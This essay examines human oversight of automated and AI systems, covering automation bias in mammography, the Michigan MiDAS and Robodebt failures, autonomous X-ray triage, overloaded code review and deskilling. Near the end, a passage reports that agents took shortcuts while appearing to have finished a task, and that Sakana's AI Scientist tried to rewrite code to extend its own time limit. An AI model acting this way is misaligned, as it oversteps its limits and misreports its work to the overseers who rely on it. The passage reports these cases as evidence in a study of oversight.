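The students followed the aid even though accurate instruments in plain view contradicted it. In their review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Manzey attribute such errors to complacency and automation bias, and argue that the two overlap and that attention is central to both. People with several things to do give less attention to a machine that has usually been right. This is often sensible, since someone who constantly watched a reliable machine would neglect everything else. They found both problems among experts as well as novices, and simple practice did not remove complacency.

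On this account, attention can fail in two ways. The person may not look at the evidence that the machine is wrong, or she may look at it without taking it in.

A recent experiment tried to observe this with eye-tracking cameras. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the study, published in July 2026 by a team led by Yan Chen at the University of Nottingham. Ten professional mammogram readers judged 60 cases without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. In the 14 cases where the tool had missed the cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the tool and 39% with it.

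The readers also looked at those images slightly less intensively when they had the tool. Their eyes came to rest 0.44 times per second instead of 0.47, and for 0.54 seconds each time instead of 0.56. These differences are only about 6% and 4%, whereas sensitivity fell by almost half. Unless their gaze changed much more at the site of the tumour than it did on average, the readers probably looked at many of the cancers and decided they were not cancer.

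In 14 cases where the tool had wrongly flagged a healthy woman, the readers still did better with it, clearing 39% compared with 21% without it. The tool displayed a score from 0 to 100 beside each mark, and showed marks with scores as low as 10, so the readers may have taken a low score to mean that the spot was probably harmless. On one normal image, where the scores were 35, 35 and 10, six of the ten readers marked something suspicious without AI, but only two did with it. This was a pilot study, and the readers always saw the cases without AI first, so some of the change could come from seeing them again.

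### Radiologists given false advice

*Automation Bias in Mammography*, published by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues in 2023, is the best-known experiment on this problem in cancer detection. In it, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of a supposed AI system. They used BI-RADS, a standard scale for categorising findings in breast images. The category helps doctors decide what to do next, but it isn't a diagnosis.

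The system suggested a category for each image. Its suggestions were correct for the first 10, which served as training. Of the remaining 40, it gave 12 a wrong category. The numbers of readers in this table come from RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from the Radiological Society of North America, which publishes the journal:

| Experience | Readers | Correct ratings when the advice was right | Correct ratings when the advice was wrong |
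|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well when the advice was right, so an organisation that tested them only on such cases would think them interchangeable. When the advice was wrong, their performance differed, and the inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow the system if it suggested too high a category. On the researchers' measure of this tendency, they scored 4.0, compared with 2.4 for the moderately experienced readers and 1.2 for the very experienced.

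If these percentages apply to the 28 right and 12 wrong suggestions in the main set, the inexperienced readers rated about 62% of images correctly. Accepting every suggestion would have given 70%, so these readers made the system's output worse, by the error formula in the section on when a human check improves on the AI alone. The very experienced readers reached only about 71%.

The experiment doesn't show exactly how much harm the wrong advice did. Diagnostic Imaging reports that the researchers acknowledged they hadn't compared these results with readings done without AI. If the 12 images with wrong advice were hard to read, the radiologists would have misjudged some of them anyway. A wrong category also doesn't always change a woman's care, since the two lowest final categories, "negative" and "benign", both normally lead to routine screening.

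The AI was simulated, and the researchers chose its errors. A real tool's errors might be harder to spot, such as missed faint tumours, or easier, because they are absurd. The system was wrong on 30% of the main set, far more often than a hospital would tolerate. This might have made the radiologists suspicious, and if so, they would rely even more on a better tool. But the 10 correct suggestions at the start may have led them to trust the system more than they should have. They may also have taken less care than they would at work, because no patient depended on their answers.

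Reading times fell over the session, according to RSNA. Growing complacency would produce this pattern, but so would getting used to the software.

This is the main reason to worry about screening programmes that show radiologists the AI's opinion as they read, as the Swedish MASAI trial did for higher-risk images. MASAI's good results are compatible with this worry, because a tool that is wrong on few images can raise a programme's average accuracy even if radiologists follow most of its errors, though the women with those images are worse off.

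### Milder results with real tools

Experiments with real AI tools include cases where following the AI was right. In *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024), three radiologists read mammograms from 758 women, half of whom had cancer. Two of them read each image and discussed any that either had flagged. They did this first without AI and then, after a six-week break, with a commercial AI tool.

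With the tool they found 284 of the 379 cancers, compared with 307 without it. They found 16 cancers that they missed without the tool, but missed 39 that they found without it. They also wrongly recalled 53 healthy women instead of 124, so in this set the tool prevented about three false recalls for each extra cancer missed overall. Few screening programmes would accept that trade-off, but ordinary screening involves far more healthy women for each cancer, so the balance there would be different.

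After seeing the AI's output, radiologists withdrew a suspicion of cancer 168 times and added one only 6 times. They were right to withdraw it in 111 of those readings, where the woman was healthy, and wrong in the other 57, where she had cancer. The AI had been set to match ordinary screening, which made it flag cases sparingly, and its output seems to have moved the radiologists towards the same setting.

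In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten trainee radiologists rated 223 breasts on their own and again four weeks later with an AI tool. The trainees changed only 9.7% of their ratings. Two experts judged some of the breasts suspicious enough for the upper BI-RADS categories. The trainees placed 72.0% of these in the upper categories on their own and 82.3% with the tool.

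This result and the one from the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues measure different things, which may partly explain why these trainees seem much less suggestible. The 9.7% covers all the tool's outputs, including the many that gave a trainee no reason to change anything. These trainees also had their own first ratings on the screen, which gave them a second anchor. Because nobody repeated the ratings without AI, some of the improvement may have come simply from looking twice.

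### When is it a mistake to move towards the AI?

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) measured both whether experts followed a wrong AI suggestion outright and whether they let it shift their estimates. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The AI improved the experts' accuracy overall.

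The researchers measured automation bias by counting the cases in which wrong AI advice overturned an expert's correct first estimate. This happened at a rate of about 7%, and earlier studies in other medical fields had found rates of 6% to 11%. The figure looks far smaller than the effect in mammography, but it excludes errors the experts would have made on their own. The mammography figures can't exclude those errors because the radiologists never gave an answer without AI.

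Anchoring needs a measure of distance. A common one is the *weight of advice*:

(final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If a pathologist first estimates that 30% of the cells are tumour cells, the AI estimates 50%, and she settles on 40%, she has moved half the distance, so the weight she gave the AI's advice is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it. People typically move only about 30% of the way towards outside advice, according to research that Rosbach and colleagues cite, but general practitioners assessing cancer risk with AI moved about 54% of the way.

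The pathologists' final estimates depended almost as much on the AI's figure as on their own earlier one. Rosbach and colleagues call this a moderate anchoring effect, but they accept that moving about halfway is generally rational. The average of two equally good, independent estimates is usually better than either, and an expert should move further if her tool is more accurate than she is. Anchoring does harm when she moves just as far towards a bad estimate as towards a good one, and we can't tell whether she does from the average weight given to the AI's figure.

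### Effort, time and workload

The *International AI Safety Report* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants were less likely to correct wrong suggestions when doing so took extra effort. Those with more favourable attitudes towards AI also corrected fewer errors. An organisation adds this kind of effort when it makes staff write a reason for each rejection but not for each approval.

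Some errors take more work to find than others. A lawyer can quickly check a date in an AI summary of a contract. But to be sure the summary hasn't left out an important clause, she has to read the contract, which is the work the tool was supposed to save.

Time pressure is a separate cause, because even people willing to check may not have time. The evidence is mixed. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, pathologists made half of the estimates under a time limit. The limit didn't make them give up correct answers more often, but when they did, their new answers were further from the truth. They also relied more on the AI overall under the limit. The paper cites two earlier studies, one of which found that people rely more on automation when time is short, and the other that they rely on it less.

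Both results are plausible. A hurried person can save time by accepting the tool's suggestion, or by ignoring it if the task is easy and the advice takes time to read.

Workload is the number of things competing for the checker's attention, with or without a deadline. The simulated pilots had to track a target while watching the gauges, and most research on automation bias has used similarly demanding combinations of tasks. Rosbach and colleagues point out that the bias also appears when people have only one task, possibly because the automated output is hard to verify. Giving a radiologist fewer other duties may therefore help less than hoped.

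An AI tool can also add to the workload. In the eye-tracking study that AuntMinnie describes, readers took a median of 25 seconds over images without marks and 34 seconds over those with four or more. But in the study by Al-Bazzaz and colleagues, the average time for a double reading fell from 21 seconds to 13 with AI. The researchers speculate that how the software displayed its results might explain why their readers sped up when those in another study slowed down. Reading times alone can't show whether readers sped up because the tool had settled the easy cases or because they had stopped searching.

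### When errors are rare

People look for what they expect to find. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used mammograms from ordinary screening, so they could compare the original decisions with those of their own radiologists working without AI. The original readers, who would have seen very few cancers in a day's work, had recalled 61% of the women with cancer and 2% of the healthy women. In the study, where half the images contained cancer, the radiologists recalled 81% and 33%.

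The researchers think their radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was in this set and unconsciously became more willing to flag an image. Other explanations are possible, since these were different radiologists and no woman would have to come back for tests.

If expectations work this way, they should also affect how people check AI. Someone who finds an error in every tenth output will keep expecting errors, but someone who finds one in every thousand will start to assume that an odd-looking result is correct and that she just hasn't understood it. Usually she'll be right. She also sees too few errors to learn much about what this tool's errors look like.

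### Fluent wording

Chatbots write wrong answers as fluently as right ones, so fluency is a weak sign of accuracy, as fine detail is in a generated picture.

In the study of skin diagnosis that Zewe describes, people without medical training trusted a language model's explanations whether they were right or wrong, and found vague or generic explanations more convincing. This makes some sense, because a person can check a specific claim, such as that a mole has a notched border on its left side, against the picture. But "features often associated with cancer" could describe almost any mole, so they would find nothing in the picture to contradict it.

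The model's help also made these users more confident in their wrong answers. Someone who has just read a fluent explanation of why her mole is harmless may be less likely to ask a doctor than someone who is still unsure.

### Explanations that persuade when the answer is wrong

An explanation can mislead even if its wording is plain and specific. People often ask for explanations to catch a tool's mistakes, but an explanation usually supports whatever answer the tool gave, so a user who gets a wrong answer also gets an argument for it. For example, a heat map may highlight a patch of skin as the reason for a cancer diagnosis. A doctor can judge whether the patch looks cancerous, but a layperson learns only where the tool found its evidence.

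Orson Xu, the study's lead author, told Zewe that clinicians compare the explanation with a diagnosis they already have in mind, while non-experts use the explanation to form an opinion. The users who deferred most were those who did worst without AI, so deferring to a good model was reasonable for them. But Marzyeh Ghassemi, another of the researchers, said that a wrong answer from the model hurt users' performance more than a right one helped it. With a poor model, the same explanations could therefore leave these users worse off than having no help.

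### Does expertise protect people?

Findings conflict on whether expertise protects people from overreliance. The clinicians in the skin study resisted wrong advice, and the pathologists with more professional experience relied less on the AI. But the very experienced radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues still misrated more than half of the images when the advice was wrong. Wrong advice also misled the clinicians in the antidepressant experiment described earlier.

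Knowing about AI may not be enough either. Sánchez cites a trial in which wrong advice from a language model misled physicians trained in AI literacy. He cautions that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies, and doesn't establish how large or lasting the harm is.

Differences between the tasks probably explain part of the disagreement. Experience helps most when it gives a person a firm opinion to weigh against the tool's. A primary care doctor may have such an opinion about a familiar rash, but a radiologist choosing between neighbouring categories on a scale may not. The tool's suggestion can then decide her choice without her feeling that she has deferred to it.

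The pathologists who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied less on the AI, but those who were more confident while using it relied on it more. An expert may feel sure of her answer because she worked it out herself or because the AI agreed with her.

### Why a better tool can make checking harder to motivate

Even people who can check an AI tool well need a reason to keep doing it. In research summarised by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, Wharton business school professors Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon describe what they call the human-AI contracting paradox. As a tool becomes more reliable, reviewers spend more of their effort on outputs that were right anyway, and employers must pay more to keep them vigilant.

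In a simplified example, an error costs the employer £5,000, and a careful check always catches it. The reviewer would want £1 for the effort of each check. The employer can't see whether she checked an output or just clicked "approve", so it pays her a fee for each output and withholds that fee if an error gets through.

| | AI wrong 10% of the time | AI wrong 0.1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 outputs | 100 | 1 |
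| Average loss that one check prevents | £500 | £5 |
| Smallest fee per output that makes checking worth her effort | £10 | £1,000 |
| Chance that 100 outputs approved unread contain no errors | 0.003% | 90% |

The fee has to be so large for the better tool because a reviewer who never checks would lose it only once in 1,000 outputs. With either tool, a check costs £1 in effort and prevents a larger average loss, so the employer wants it done. But with the better tool, the employer would have to pay £1,000 per output to prevent an average loss of £5, so it would do better to dismiss the reviewer and accept the occasional error.

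The employer could instead pay a bonus for each error caught. A £1,000 bonus paid once in every 1,000 outputs would cost an average of £1 per output. This is much cheaper, but the reviewer may work for weeks without earning a bonus, and might reasonably prefer a job with steadier pay. Monitoring her results won't help much, because a reviewer who approves 100 outputs unread will let no errors through nine times out of ten.

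The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative holds that professional norms alone can't sustain attention when an AI rarely fails. The flight simulator results are consistent with this, but they are weak evidence about doctors. The participants were students earning course credit who had little at stake, while a radiologist has strong reasons besides pay to care whether she misses a tumour.

According to the same summary, a rational employer might prefer a less reliable tool because it keeps people engaged. That would be a mistake with the two tools in the table, because even if reviewers caught 95 of the worse tool's 100 errors, 5 would remain, compared with 1 from the better tool without any check. The argument works only when the tools' error rates are closer. For example, a tool that is wrong 2% of the time leaves 2 errors in 1,000 outputs if reviewers catch 90% of its errors, while a tool that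 is wrong 0.5% of the time leaves 5 if nobody really checks it.

Predicting where a tool will fail therefore helps a great deal. Suppose the better tool's one error in 1,000 images is always among the 10 that show a breast implant. A radiologist who knows this can check those 10 carefully, with a 1 in 10 chance of finding an error in each, the same as with the worse tool.

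## What happens after the check is removed

A careless reviewer can start paying attention again. Removing the review is harder to undo, because the organisation stops learning about the tool's errors and may eventually have nobody left who could spot them.

Without the check, errors that a reviewer would have caught can take effect. If nobody corrects them, the organisation has no record of them, so the tool looks more reliable than it is. Managers may then give it more work and check the rest of its output less. Meanwhile, the people who could judge that output may lose practice or leave.

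Suppose a benefits office uses a tool that is wrong in 200 of every 10,000 decisions. Reviewers catch 160 of these errors, and the office learns of 4 of the other 40 through complaints, so it records 164. If it then dismisses the reviewers, all 200 errors take effect, and the office learns of a tenth of them, or 20, through complaints. The recorded error rate falls from about 1.6% to 0.2%, while the number of wrong decisions that reach people rises from 40 to 200. A manager who saw only the recorded errors would think the tool was making about one-eighth as many mistakes as before.

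The evidence for the five steps comes from different settings, so the sequence as a whole is still a hypothesis:

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Errors take effect | Two government benefit systems |
| Nobody records corrections | Inferred; it follows unless complaints, appeals or audits do the reviewers' job |
| The tool looks more reliable than it is | Mostly inferred; figures on appeals from one of the benefit systems suggest how misleading a record can be |
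| Reliance grows | Experiments in which people watched a usually reliable machine less; inferred for whole organisations |
| Checkers lose practice or leave | One observational study of doctors, and randomised studies of learners |

Researchers can avoid the second and third steps by keeping human readers during a test, as the AITIC trial did for the mammograms its AI had cleared. A hospital that adopts the same filter without those readers no longer has human assessments of the cleared mammograms to learn from.

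### Michigan's fraud findings

In October 2013 Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched MiDAS, a computer system that could handle a fraud case from start to finish without any official looking at it. According to the court opinion *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (Justia, 2020), the system flagged a claim, sent a questionnaire, decided whether there had been fraud, sent a notice and began collecting money from the claimant. Staff could also carry out some of these stages.

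MiDAS made its decisions with logic trees, which are fixed series of questions that lead to a conclusion. According to the federal appeals court ruling in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute* (FindLaw), MiDAS issued a finding of fraud if a person didn't return the questionnaire or chose certain multiple-choice answers. If the person didn't protest within 30 days, the finding became final. Months or years later, the state might refuse them new benefits, take their tax refund or deduct money from their wages.

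The four people in that case had already stopped receiving benefits when the agency flagged them. Someone in that position could easily miss a letter or message from an office she no longer dealt with. A human investigator might have wondered why she hadn't replied, but under the logic tree, her silence counted as a reason to find fraud.

The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases in August 2015 and later reviewed the findings that people hadn't appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the final figures:

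| Who made the original finding | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| The computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| The computer program, followed by an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

A higher figure, 93%, often appears in accounts of MiDAS. It comes from an earlier state review of only some of the cases (reported in Michigan Public's *State review*, 2016).

According to the agency, people in most of the reversed cases had received benefits they weren't entitled to but hadn't intended to commit fraud. They may have owed some money back, but the state had no good grounds to accuse them of fraud or penalise them for it.

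A record of complaints can be an unreliable guide to how many findings are wrong. People had appealed in 4,955 cases, about 7% of the total. When the agency reviewed the findings that nobody had appealed, it reversed about 70% of them. An official who assumed that unchallenged findings were correct would have thought that at least 93% of all the findings were sound.

The error rate in the table is half as high for cases that investigators handled, but they may have received stronger cases to begin with, since the agency didn't assign cases at random. The table also includes only cases that ended in a fraud penalty, which leaves out any accusation that an investigator rejected. It therefore can't show how many false accusations the investigators stopped, which matters most in judging a human check.

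The table does show that human reviewers missed many false findings, and a flawed rule explains much of this. Employers reported wages by quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $500 every week, including the eight for which she truthfully reported no wages.

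The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives interim figures for cases with some staff involvement. The agency had reversed 47.5% of those cases so far. It attributed 72% of the reversals to this averaging of wages, which the US Department of Labor had by then disallowed, so it reversed only about 13% of the cases for other reasons. An investigator who accepted the averaged wages as evidence would have confirmed the computer's mistake however carefully she worked. She needed weekly pay records and permission to doubt the rule to catch it.

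Correcting the errors took years. The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement followed, for which the people affected had waited nearly nine years (University of Michigan, 2024). The appeals court granted two of the agency's supervisors immunity because it wasn't clearly established in law that procedures like these were unconstitutional, but it didn't decide whether they were.

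### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake with averages. Before it began, the welfare department compared the income people had declared with their tax records. Compliance officers then checked the files of about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year for information that might explain the difference. Robodebt automated much of this work and extended it to far more people.

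The Robodebt scheme spread a person's income evenly over a period, although her benefits depended on what she had earned each fortnight. A student who worked only in the summer could appear to have earned money in the months she was claiming benefits. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, found that this use of income averaging was neither accurate nor lawful.

AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's report as finding "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying debts during the scheme's online phase. Debts based on incorrect data went out with no review. This is a harsher verdict than the EDPS's, which described a human check that staff often neglected.

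Neither Robodebt nor MiDAS was a modern learning system. According to CDOTrends' *The Robodebt Scandal*, the Australian government had hoped to use AI, but its advisers warned that the data might not be good enough. The government used fixed business rules instead. The commission described these rules as having no ability to go beyond specific, defined actions, as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

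These cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a current AI tool would be wrong. They do show how quickly one mistake can spread when nobody has to approve each decision. A program that wrongly averages wages can harm everyone whose records fit the pattern, not just the one person an official would harm by making the same mistake in a single case. Restoring human review wouldn't have been enough if the reviewer still had to apply the averaging rule. But the rule was written down, and anyone who understood seasonal work could have predicted how it would fail. A learned model may have no such rule to read, so finding a systematic error depends more on examining its decisions.

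### Removing the check after testing

Some medical tools work without a human check under much safer conditions. One replaces the specialist who would otherwise examine photographs of a patient's eyes for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Sánchez describes a trial with 900 people in which the system detected 87.2% of those with the disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It met targets that the researchers had set in advance for the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA).

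The FDA authorised the system in 2018, under the name IDx-DR. Clinics could use it only for adults aged 22 or over who had diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy. It looks for retinopathy that is more than mild. If it finds any, the patient goes to an eye specialist, and if not, she should have another test in 12 months. It can also report that the photographs aren't good enough to judge.

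Suppose 1,000 people take the test and 100 of them have the disease. At the trial's rates, the system would refer 87 of these, along with 84 healthy people. A specialist would examine all 171, so the healthy people would lose some time but wouldn't receive unnecessary treatment. The 13 people the system missed would go home undiagnosed, though most would have another chance to be diagnosed if they came back a year later.

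An accusation from MiDAS could become final without any official examining it. With the retinal system, an expert examines patients who test positive, so only negative results go without a human check, and the system's designers could estimate from the trial how many of those would be wrong.

Software that reports normal chest X-rays follows the same plan. It clears images in which it finds nothing abnormal and leaves the rest to a radiologist. In 2022 the Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for one such product, ChestLink. A medical device needs this mark to be sold in the European Union.

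Vasilev, Bazhin and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, reviewed 11 studies of such software. The counts they collected make it possible to calculate both how many of the abnormal X-rays each tool missed and how many of the X-rays it cleared were really abnormal:

| Where the X-rays came from | X-rays | Share cleared by the AI | Share of abnormal X-rays missed | Abnormal X-rays per 10,000 cleared |
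|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive screening, Russia | 575,549 | 54.8% | 0.1% | 9 |
| Visa screening, United Arab Emirates | 1,309,443 | 71.5% | 3.8% | 8 |
| General population, India | 1,012,851 | 99.8% | 33.3% | 10 |
| Hospitals, the Netherlands | 1,670 | 53.0% | 8.0% | 203 |
| Hospitals, Denmark | 1,529 | 8.5% | 0.9% | 769 |

The Indian and Danish results show why a hospital needs both numbers. The tool in India missed a third of the abnormal X-rays, but abnormalities were so rare that only 1 in 1,000 cleared images contained one. A clinic that sampled a few hundred cleared images might find no errors and think the tool was excellent. The Danish tool missed fewer than 1% of abnormal X-rays, but most of the patients had something wrong, so about 1 in 13 of the few images it cleared was abnormal. A tool that is safe for screening healthy people may therefore be unsafe for patients who are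 already ill.

Vasilev and colleagues conclude that the technology is ready for clinical practice. Their evidence is weaker than one might expect from the number of X-rays. They rated 5 of the 11 studies as having a high risk of bias, and only one large study took place under real working conditions. Vasilev was also the first author of that study, the Russian one in the table.

The Russian figures are puzzling. They include no false alarms, so every X-ray that the AI didn't clear must have counted as abnormal. That would make 45% of the X-rays abnormal, but the review gives a usual range of 1% to 20%. If the true figure was 5%, the same 290 missed X-rays would be 1% of the abnormal ones instead of the published 0.1%, which would still be a good result.

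These tools are still much better suited to working alone than MiDAS was. Researchers measured the tools' errors first, the tools do one narrow job, and uncertain or abnormal cases go to a person. But a hospital that stops reading cleared X-rays may not notice if a change in its patients, machines or software makes the tool less accurate.

### When there is more code than people can read

A human check can also shrink without anyone deciding to remove it. AI tools now write much of the code at some software companies, and can produce it faster than engineers can read it. An engineer normally submits a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague examines before it becomes part of the product. The colleague may comment, ask for corrections or simply approve it.

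In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of completed pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. The company reached the target in the tenth month. By then about 90% of pull requests were labelled as written by AI.

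The total number of pull requests had risen to 3.1 times its earlier level, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each had about twice as much to review. The reviews changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | about 39% | about 21% |
| Approval by a person without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
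| A review by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests with no human review rose about ninefold, more than their share of the total did, because the total also grew. If there were 1,000 pull requests in a given period before, about 110 had no human review. In a period of the same length at the end, there would be 3,100, and about 990 would have none.

The typical reviewer kept writing comments in about three reviews a month, while her approvals without comment roughly doubled. She probably gave each of those approvals less thought than before, though an approval without comment doesn't prove inattention, since a careful reviewer may find nothing wrong with the code.

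He and colleagues found no sudden fall in quality. Engineers didn't withdraw a larger share of changes after completing them. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Some of the earlier reviewing may have been unnecessary. But these measures miss faults that nobody has noticed yet, as well as code that works today but will be hard to maintain. The AI reviewers may also have caught errors that people used to catch.

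The case is only partial evidence for the five steps. The company relied more on automation as human checking decreased, but the immediate reason was that reviewers couldn't keep up. The study doesn't show that a clean record had misled managers. Its main measure of success, the number of completed pull requests, would have gone up whether or not managers had been misled.

AI agents, which plan how to reach a given goal and act through other software, make a thorough check even harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, an experiment published in October 2026, researchers gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes wrong in a hidden way. Participants were often highly confident even when they missed the hidden defects. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have revealed the problem, and others saw evidence of a defect but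 misread it.

An agent might write a program to add up a company's invoices but leave out those in foreign currencies. The program runs without an error message and produces a plausible total. An engineer who tests it on ten domestic invoices has made a real effort to check it, but she will find the mistake only if she thinks to include a foreign one.

*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex do ordinary research tasks. The lab runs an agent on a task, then examines its output and the log of its actions. Sometimes an agent appeared to have completed a task, but closer review showed it had taken a shortcut or used misaligned data. A scientist who saw only the finished chart could easily have accepted the result.

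Passi and Singh also recount a 2024 incident with the AI Scientist, a system the company Sakana AI built to automate research. When experiments ran past the researchers' time limit, the system tried to change the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. The results might have looked normal, so a person would have had to examine what the system did along the way.

Reading every step of an agent's work would catch more of these problems, but it would take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. Passi and Singh argue that people with too little information or control only appear to supervise, and may take the blame when something goes wrong. It's unclear how common this is, because researchers are only beginning to study how people oversee AI in real workplaces (*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, 2026).

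### Bainbridge's argument about practice

The reviewers described so far had the skill to find errors, even if they lacked the time or the chance. *Ironies of Automation*, a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, argued that automation also erodes that skill. She was writing about people who supervised industrial plants and other automated processes.

Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a job partly because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't automate. Operators who used to run the plant now watch the machine and take over if it fails. To take over, they need to know how to run the plant, and that skill fades without use. They also need a sense of what state the plant is in, which they used to get from controlling it.

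When a machine handles all the ordinary situations, the operator has to step in only in unusual ones, so she needs more skill than before but gets less practice. For this reason, Bainbridge thought that the most successful automation, which rarely needs a person, might require the greatest investment in training.

She also warned that the problem could stay hidden for a generation. The first people to supervise an automated plant have usually run it by hand, so they do the job well. Their successors will never have run it by hand, so a company that judged its arrangement by the first group's performance would be too optimistic about the second.

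The argument applies to some AI tools better than to others. A radiologist who reads every image before seeing the AI's result still gets practice, while one who reads only the images the AI hasn't cleared gets less. If a clinic leaves retinal screening to software, its staff get no practice reading retinal photographs. That matters little if eye specialists elsewhere keep the skill, but a great deal if every clinic relies on those specialists and nobody trains new ones.

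### Colonoscopy with and without AI

A 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues is the best-known evidence that doctors might lose skill after working with AI. In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can mark suspected growths on the video as she works. The standard measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

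The tools help while doctors are using them. Sánchez describes two randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% and from 20.3% to 29.1%. Budzyń and colleagues asked what happens when doctors used to the AI work without it.

Researchers studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021. From then on, whether a doctor had AI help depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with examinations done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the later patients, 39 more than they did.

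The drop is unlikely to be due to chance alone, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. But the study was observational and had no comparison group of similar doctors who never received AI, so anything else that changed at the centres around the same time could have contributed.

The doctors' workload is one possible explanation. The centres did 795 of these colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Doctors who had to fit in many more examinations may have searched less thoroughly, even if they had lost no skill.

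The patients may also have differed. Those aged 60 or over had more than three times the odds of a detected adenoma, so even a modest shift towards younger patients would lower the rate. The researchers still found a clear decline after adjusting for age and sex, but they couldn't adjust for unrecorded differences.

The results with AI are another reason for doubt. In the second period, doctors using AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, fewer than they had found without it a few months earlier. Given the large gains in the trials, one would expect a much higher figure. Perhaps the doctors' skill had declined so much that the AI only partly made up for it. But busier doctors or healthier patients would also have lowered detection with and without AI, and this explanation seems at least as likely.

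Even if AI did cause the decline, *deskilling* may be the wrong word for it. Doctors who have done thousands of colonoscopies would be unlikely to forget in three months what an adenoma looks like. They may instead have got used to waiting for the AI's mark and searched less actively when it was off. That habit could harm patients just as much, but it might disappear after a few weeks of work without AI, whereas a lost skill would require retraining. Three months of detection rates aren't enough to tell which happened.

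Simulations don't settle the question either. In *Cognitive Amplification vs Cognitive Delegation in Human-AI Systems*, Di Santi and Florida (2026) modelled people who depend on AI and lose ability, but they assumed the loss of ability. They also propose measuring real skill loss as the change in a person's unaided performance divided by the time between two tests. By that measure, the Polish doctors lost about 2 percentage points a month. Projecting that rate forward would be a mistake, because it implies that they would find no adenomas within another year.

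Skill loss also has to be weighed against the tool's benefit. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by 9 percentage points when it is on, and doctors used to it do 6 points worse when it is off. Patients as a group are better off as long as the AI is on for more than 40% of examinations. A clinic where it always works might reasonably accept the loss, but tools can fail for many patients, as the coding error in Aberdeen's breast screening showed. The calculation also leaves out the growths that the AI misses, which a doctor who has stopped searching for herself will be less likely to find.

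### People who never learn the skill

An experienced doctor can lose a skill by relying on AI, but someone who uses AI from the start may never acquire it, and may not notice, because her work looks good while the tool is available.

Randomised experiments provide better evidence for this than the colonoscopy study does for skill loss. In one, published by Bastani and colleagues in 2025, nearly 1,000 secondary school students in Turkey practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on the practice problems than those without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam where no one had AI. A third group, whose version gave hints prepared by teachers instead of full answers, did even better in practice and about as well in the exam as those who had practised without AI.

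Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published by the AI company Anthropic in January 2026, studied 52 developers, most of them junior, as they completed tasks with a programming library they hadn't used before. Half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz on the library without AI. The developers who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster.

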